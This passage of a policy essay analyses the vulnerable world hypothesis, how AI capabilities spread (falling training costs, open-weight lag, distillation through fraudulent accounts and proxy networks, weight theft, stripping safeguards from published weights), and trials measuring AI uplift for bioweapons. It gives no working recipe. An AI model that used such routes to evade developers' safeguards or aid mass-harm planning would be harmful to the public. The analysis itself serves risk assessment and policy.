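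Justifying the system requires comparing this risk with the one it removes. Surveillance prevents devastation only if a black ball turns up, but people live with its dangers either way. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a Type-1 technology will appear and the system will prevent the devastation. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the devastation, a system that adds more than a one-in-ten chance of such tyranny does more harm than good. The system would also have to stay in place indefinitely, so even a small yearly chance of somebody taking it over would add up.

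Bostrom suggests two ways to reduce the danger. Designers could make the system work only with the permission of several independent parties, and a well-meaning project started in calm times might prevent a worse one from starting in a crisis. He leaves open how likely either is to succeed in practice.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) are more concerned about who would be in charge. They regard the hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They warn that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity, as people have done before in the name of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the wider danger that scholars of existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

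The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair defence against the charge that Bostrom wants total surveillance now, but it doesn't settle who would judge the size of the threat. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, which is the kind of power that worries Hobson and Corry.

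Surveillance might also create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so more surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the residual would change the risk only slightly once a Type-1 technology was widespread. The effect would matter more if few people had the technology or if, as Ćirković expects, an attack required several people to work together.

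### Inventions that protect

Each ball in Bostrom's urn has a fixed colour, but real inventions can make one another less dangerous, as a vaccine does for a virus. Bostrom allows for this elsewhere in his argument, where he says that a vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. He also admits that differential technological development makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours. The objection about fixed colours is therefore stronger against the urn than against the hypothesis, which can be true even if protective inventions are common, as long as one of them comes too late.

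Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that people can see the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. He points out that a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part, because he knows how the main groups of parts work together. But a map of dangerous technologies could also help people who are looking for them, which was Szilard's problem. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives an example. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Fortunately, it still required about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide.

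Protective inventions don't automatically arrive in time. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, notes that many kinds of safety benefit people who haven't paid for them, so markets provide too little safety.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), replaces the urn with a landscape in which a robot searches for rewards and might fall into a trap. The robot can avoid areas that look dangerous, just as people can hold back risky lines of research. But it can also weaken the ground by digging, a danger Manheim adds to Bostrom's list. Harmless inventions can come to depend on one another so heavily that one failure brings down the rest. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 63% chance of failing. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought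 pigment from the same factory.

Such a collapse can happen without anyone intending it, so better policing wouldn't prevent it. Manheim proposes investing in technologies that make systems more resilient. He considers his hypothesis compatible with Bostrom's. It also bears on misuse, because an attacker can do more damage when many systems depend on one. Resilience would limit that damage without surveillance of the whole population.

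### From a thought experiment to a real technology

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, and Bostrom doesn't identify any existing technology as a black ball. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warned against relying too much on governance.

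Nielsen answers the complaint that all this is speculation by pointing out how implausible the real atomic bomb once seemed. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, said it would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also calculates that electricity with the energy of a kilotonne of explosive would cost only about $50,000, so the energy in a bomb does not explain why bombs are hard to make.

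He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, however, any of them could start a fire with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and it would spread across the sands and consume everything in its path.

These examples show that a danger can be real even if nobody suspects it, but not that such a danger is likely on Earth, since Nielsen designed his planet to be easy to destroy. He treats the question as open and contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. Humanity's record so far is some evidence for the friendlier view, but weaker evidence when it comes to technologies that are only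 now becoming possible. The most convincing proof of Bostrom's hypothesis would be an actual recipe for mass destruction, and Nielsen urges scientists to resist the temptation to look for one.

Nielsen once thought that only the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether such recipes exist. He now thinks that other facts about the world matter too. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. An AI model that would be a black ball in a world that had neglected its defences could therefore be a grey one if the world had prepared.

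## How a capability spreads beyond its first developers

The faster a dangerous capability spreads, the less time the world has to prepare for it. Claim 2 in the argument is that any fixed capability becomes cheap and widespread. A newcomer can get a capability by training a model from scratch, downloading someone else's, training a model on another model's answers, stealing a model's weights or using another person's account. Training from scratch is usually the slowest route but also the hardest to prevent, because it requires no help or carelessness from the first developer.

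### The falling cost of training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates of both trends. The number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods halved the calculations needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training to a given standard about 3.6-fold a year.

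The prices in the same paper suggest similar rates. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, which would be about a threefold drop each year.

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today. Small differences in the yearly rate soon become large differences in price:

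| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $50 million | $12.5 million | $3.1 million |
| Threefold | $33 million | $3.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Fourfold | $25 million | $1.6 million | $0.1 million |

Newer models suggest that a threefold yearly fall in the calculations needed to train a model of a given capability is, if anything, a low estimate. The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists estimates of the calculations used to train some of them. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the calculations, a fall of nearly threefold a year. GLM-4.7, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in December 2025, scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,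 released ten months earlier, with 7.5 times fewer calculations. If that pair were typical, the number of calculations needed would be falling more than tenfold a year.

Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and estimates of training calculations are uncertain. A reasonable current range for the trend is about threefold to tenfold a year, with much better support for the lower end. The calculations in the final training run are also only part of the expense. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large model is a difficult engineering problem that takes talented researchers. Five years on, someone with $0.4 million and no experience still could not build the model in the example.

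### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the consequences with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on computing power. The function f_h converts the money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into the performance p of the finished model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance requires less money each year, so more people can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance each year, which the paper calls the performance effect.

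In the threefold example, a company that can spend only $3.7 million has to wait three years before it can train the model that originally cost $100 million, and a person with $10,000 would have to wait more than eight. A developer that still spends $100 million after three years can train a model that would have cost $2.7 billion at the start, so it remains ahead.

A fixed capability can therefore spread, as claim 2 requires, even while the richest developers keep their lead. If today's best model can help somebody cause a disaster, it will still be able to when better models exist, unless defences have improved.

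The first developers' lead can disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer build a noticeably better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws first. At a ceiling they would lose that advantage, although they could still run more copies of their models.

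In the basic model, everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and people can use only AI models they train themselves. In reality, the leading developers have greatly increased their spending, which widens their lead. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, over twenty times as much as GPT-3. The leaders also keep more of their methods secret, which makes it harder for others to catch up. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

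But large developers may not always be first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as many calculations to train as GPT-3. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous even if it took little computing power to train, and nobody would get a few years' warning from seeing the capability in a large company's model first.

The third assumption matters most for the speed of diffusion. If people could use only models they had trained themselves, and training costs fell threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leader, which suggests that much of the speed of diffusion comes from something other than falling costs.

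### Getting a capability without developing it

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can immediately use its capabilities for the cost of running it, without paying to train it. They can also remove its safeguards. The capabilities available to an attacker then depend far more on how much the best-funded publisher can spend on training than on the attacker's own training budget.

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The stronger model's developer has already worked out how to produce good answers, so the second developer avoids much of that work. Estimates of the computation used to train the second developer's model don't include the work it avoided. Distillation requires a reasonably capable model to start from, and it works only if outsiders can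 use the stronger model or obtain its answers.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and another US House committee reported on their joint investigation into Chinese open-weight models. According to their report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect answers from leading American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted this way.

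Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Z.ai's latest model, suggests the simplest explanation is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua University research group and released its first GLM model in 2021, so it has been developing its models longer than almost any competitor. Distillation, or learning from another model's answers, also takes skill, so both explanations can be true. The committees were arguing for action against Chinese developers, so their use of "much" warrants some caution. The balance matters for policy because keeping a new model from the public should delay imitators considerably if distillation explains most of the speed, but for less time if skill does.

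Thieves who steal a frontier model's weights get the model itself, with no lag. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of work and measures far beyond what leading AI companies do now. They add that thieves could use the stolen software to build more powerful systems without first recruiting a team of skilled researchers. Theft does not necessarily make a capability widespread, though. A government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas a criminal might sell or leak it.

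A person can also use a closed model through a stolen account or buy access from a reseller. This takes no training or special hardware, and the model can be the newest one on the market. But the model's safeguards remain in place, and the developer can close the account once it notices the abuse. The access can still have lasting effects if someone uses it for distillation, because closing the account doesn't erase the answers already collected.

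### How far behind the best open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which no model was significantly better.

The estimate is generous to open-weight models because of how Epoch defined "significantly." The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

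An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, but the lag has varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a benchmark called WeirdML, it took more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek published the first really capable open-weight model of that type four months after o1-preview's release.

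Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models* compared results on both kinds of benchmark and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

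In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. The gap was wider on a private test that CAISI had written, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos scored 80%. The private test may be harder, so tuning to public tests needn't explain the whole difference, but the public scores alone would have made the models look much closer.

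A lag in months and a gap in scores also measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how quickly a fixed capability spread, while the nine-point gap shows how much better a model defenders might have if they can use the best closed one.

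### The lag in cyber skills

General scores are a poor guide to any particular danger, so the lag on cyber tasks is more useful. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

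AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to others that usually require more than ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got as far in that simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

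AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model gets stuck, it may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks also have no staff trying to stop the intruder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The narrowing since 2025 is plausible, but a comparison of a few models can't show whether it will continue.

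AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Some evidence came within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3*, the developer's description of the model, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The model's cyber skill grew faster than Z.ai expected, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests.

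GLM-5.3 has caught up with Anthropic at finding flaws but not at building working exploits, according to Z.ai's own scores. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. On ExploitBench, which tests building working exploits, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In April, Alex Stamos guessed that open-weight models would need about six months to catch up at finding flaws, but if Z.ai's figures are right, they needed about four.

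Outside assessments of GLM-5.3 differ. An American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier. The committee also reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of cyber benchmarks. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model can be close to the frontier at building exploits and further behind across a range of cyber skills. But they make it hard to accept the committees' claim that Chinese models are no longer six months behind in cybersecurity as a whole.

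| Assessment | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 months |
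| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

These comparisons generally measure from the date a company releases or announces a closed model. The interval can be longer when measured from when the capability first existed, because the company may have had the model for some time before that date. Somebody with a stolen account can get the capability much sooner than these comparisons suggest.

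### What could slow the spread

The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the base model of GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 700 gigabytes of memory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with specialised data-centre chips.

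Renting is cheap, however. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for similar closed models. The hardware requirements therefore make the model hard to run privately but do little to make it expensive to use. A criminal who rents must also go through a company that may keep records. The need to rent may be temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

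Developers might stop publishing weights, and several already keep some of their strongest models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through a service, though both companies have published the weights of other models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If all the leading publishers stopped, the lag would grow, perhaps to the years it would take if capabilities spread only through falling training costs.

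If only one developer stopped, the effect would be much smaller. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, for example, the world would have gained a couple of months. The best open-weight model in AISI's comparison would have been DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from November 2025. In June, the lag behind closed models on those tasks would have been nearly seven months instead of four. But another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, then announced Kimi K3, which performed better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests by CAISI and AISI.

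Controls on the sale of advanced chips make computing power scarcer and more expensive for the developers they target. In the threefold example, a control that doubled a developer's costs would delay it by about eight months, and one that raised them tenfold by about two years. Z.ai is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, and has still produced two of the strongest open-weight models. The restrictions may have slowed it, but nobody knows what it would have done with more chips. GLM-5.3 shows, however, that a developer can make large gains in a dangerous skill without training a new base model.

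AI companies can make distillation harder by finding and closing accounts that collect answers on a large scale, and by showing users less of a model's reasoning. But someone copying a model can spread requests over many accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. These measures are most useful soon after a release, before anyone has collected enough answers to train on.

These obstacles can lengthen the lag, but none is likely to make it permanent while training costs keep falling. Claim 2 is therefore well supported for the general and cyber skills that researchers have measured. It is less certain for other dangerous capabilities, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about them from its cyber results. Skills that depend on scarce data could spread more slowly, as could knowledge of hazardous biology if model publishers leave it out of their training data. But in OpenAI's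 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did almost as well on practical biology as the company's closed frontier model.

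## Who has both the wish and the means to cause mass harm

Claim 1 in the argument is that some AI capability lets a small group do great harm, and claim 3 is that some of the people who get it will want to use it that way. Biological weapons are the hardest test of both claims. A contagious disease could kill millions, but very few terrorists have tried to spread one, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

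### Attempts so far

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had advantages that most would-be mass murderers lack: tens of thousands of followers, a large fortune, members with scientific training and its own laboratories. Japanese police were also slow to investigate a religious organisation. In the years before the subway attack, the cult repeatedly tried to produce biological agents and spread them in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. In the subway attack, the cult used sarin, a chemical weapon that isn't contagious, and killed 14 people, including a victim who died in 2020.

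Other biological attacks have been rare and small. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

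Soldiers tried to spread disease much earlier. In 1763, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Sir Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, wrote to another officer about using blankets to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred people died of smallpox in Ohio Country that year, but nobody knows how many of them caught it because of the plot.

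These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they leave out any plot that collapsed before anyone noticed it. They do show that some people want to use disease as a weapon, and that money and scientific training don't guarantee a successful attack. If the FBI was right about Ivins, one experienced scientist with access to a government laboratory killed more people with a biological weapon than a rich cult did.

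### Why money and instructions were not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, explains such failures in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so people learn it through practice, often beside someone more experienced, and can't fully write it down.

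Organisation matters too, because no single person knows everything a weapons programme requires. Specialists have to share what they know and learn from one another's mistakes. Secrecy makes this harder, since a group hiding from the police has to limit what each member knows and can't ask outsiders for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded state programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected.

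In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, is also sceptical of easy recipes for bioweapons. A scientist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, a skill that textbooks alone can't teach.

The number of steps is another obstacle. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. She concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some steps.

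That conclusion depends on how many steps AI helps with. Suppose it raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% at each step where it helps. If it helps with three of the seven steps, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to about 2%. If it helps with all seven, the chance rises to about 8%, ten times the original. This is why a modest benefit at every step could matter more than a large benefit at one. Nobody knows the real odds, though, and an attacker who can repeat a failed step has a better chance than this calculation suggests.

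### The link between intent and ability

The best-known version of the argument that AI changes this situation is *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei reasons that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Somebody who could release a plague would probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A "disturbed loner" might attack a school but could not make a biological weapon.

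He fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive". A model could guide an untrained person through a complex process over weeks or months and help correct mistakes, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have an expert's abilities without the training and career that make most experts unlikely to attack.

A rough calculation shows why the link matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens. Suppose that one person in a million in the general population would use this ability for mass murder, and that experts are ten times less likely to. The expected number of willing attackers among the experts is then 0.003. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million ordinary people, the expected number would be 30. The number of capable people would have grown a thousandfold, but the expected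 number of willing attackers among them would have grown ten thousandfold.

The one-in-a-million figure is again only an illustration. But if Amodei is right about experts, the newcomers would be more inclined to attack than the people who already have the ability, but also worse at everything the AI doesn't help with, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

The link between ability and good behaviour has exceptions. Amodei mentions Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs. He thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual. But in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he accepts that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". This makes the link weaker for terrorist groups than for loners. Educated terrorists could have studied biology or recruited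 biologists, but most apparently chose not to.

Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon may not want to. A disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work might also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, prepare for a long time. He would bet against an immediate attack once the means become widely available, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

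The wish to kill as many people as possible can lead to mass harm only if it occurs in someone who also has the patience, the materials and enough luck to complete the work. Amodei is therefore too quick to write that the wish "only has to materialize once". David Manheim, quoted in Transformer, suggests asking first why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people don't want to take part in it. Anyone can already kill several people with a car or a fire, and almost nobody does, which is good evidence that few people have the wish. It is weaker evidence of how many of those few would choose a deadlier method if it became easy.

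### What AI adds on paper

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than they would with other resources, such as a search engine. It is one way to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. A frightening answer from a chatbot doesn't establish uplift, because the user might have found the same information elsewhere.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's experience is a reason to test the models properly, but finding out whether he or the companies are right requires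 comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made such a comparison for work that people can do at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

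The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices could therefore gain a lot just by learning to use the models well. But the test consists of written questions, and a person who can answer them may still be unable to do the experiment.

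Planning an attack is closer to what a malicious actor would need to do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, asked people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants used a model and others used only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

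The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological plans. Good instructions therefore don't necessarily make a whole plan more likely to work. An earlier RAND Corporation trial, which used models from the summer of 2023, found no significant effect on biological plans.

### What AI adds in a laboratory

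*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on novices. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and gave the others access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers.

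The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These results point to a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main measure because the researchers designed the combined analysis after the trial.

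The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because far fewer people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own commentary, concludes with some confidence that AI didn't have a large effect, but says a precise estimate would require more participants.

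The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. They also paid participants by the hour, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. But participants could work for only four hours a day, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined person with more time might have got more help from the same models.

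The results fit poorly with a simple account of tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected one task, keeping cells alive, to be hard to learn without a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which suggests video can convey some of the skills that people used to learn only in person.

Model errors caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the trial for the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants began by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Many people in the AI group asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 people went into the final stage with a choice that could have worked. The original analysis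 had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose wrongly may have been less capable than the 29, and so might also have done worse at the hands-on stage. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Better models can remove this part of the barrier even if their users are no more skilled at hands-on work.

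### Newer models and more experienced users

No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have been published for 2026 models, so the evidence on them comes mostly from written exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Anthropic reported that even the best plans were not fully workable.

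This benefit was larger and clearer than any that novices have shown in planning biological attacks, perhaps because biologists can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. People with this training far outnumber experienced virologists, and they start closer to success than the novices in the laboratory trial. Studies of novices alone could therefore miss the first group that AI helps to a dangerous degree.

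In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A doubling is compatible with the laboratory trial, but a tripling at each task lies outside the trial's interval. The measurements and the trial may not conflict, because companies have mostly measured plans and answers rather than laboratory work. Amodei also believes that models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process, though no published trial has shown this.

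In November 2026, Reflection, a newer developer, reported a small trial comparing how much its model Beam and the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither offered material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because the sample was too small for a significant result and comparing two models doesn't show how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

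| Source | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with little training | Planned attacks | Material benefit confirmed only for radiological plans |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
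| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Wrote plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices | Wrote plans with one of two models | Too small to be conclusive |

### What different attackers want

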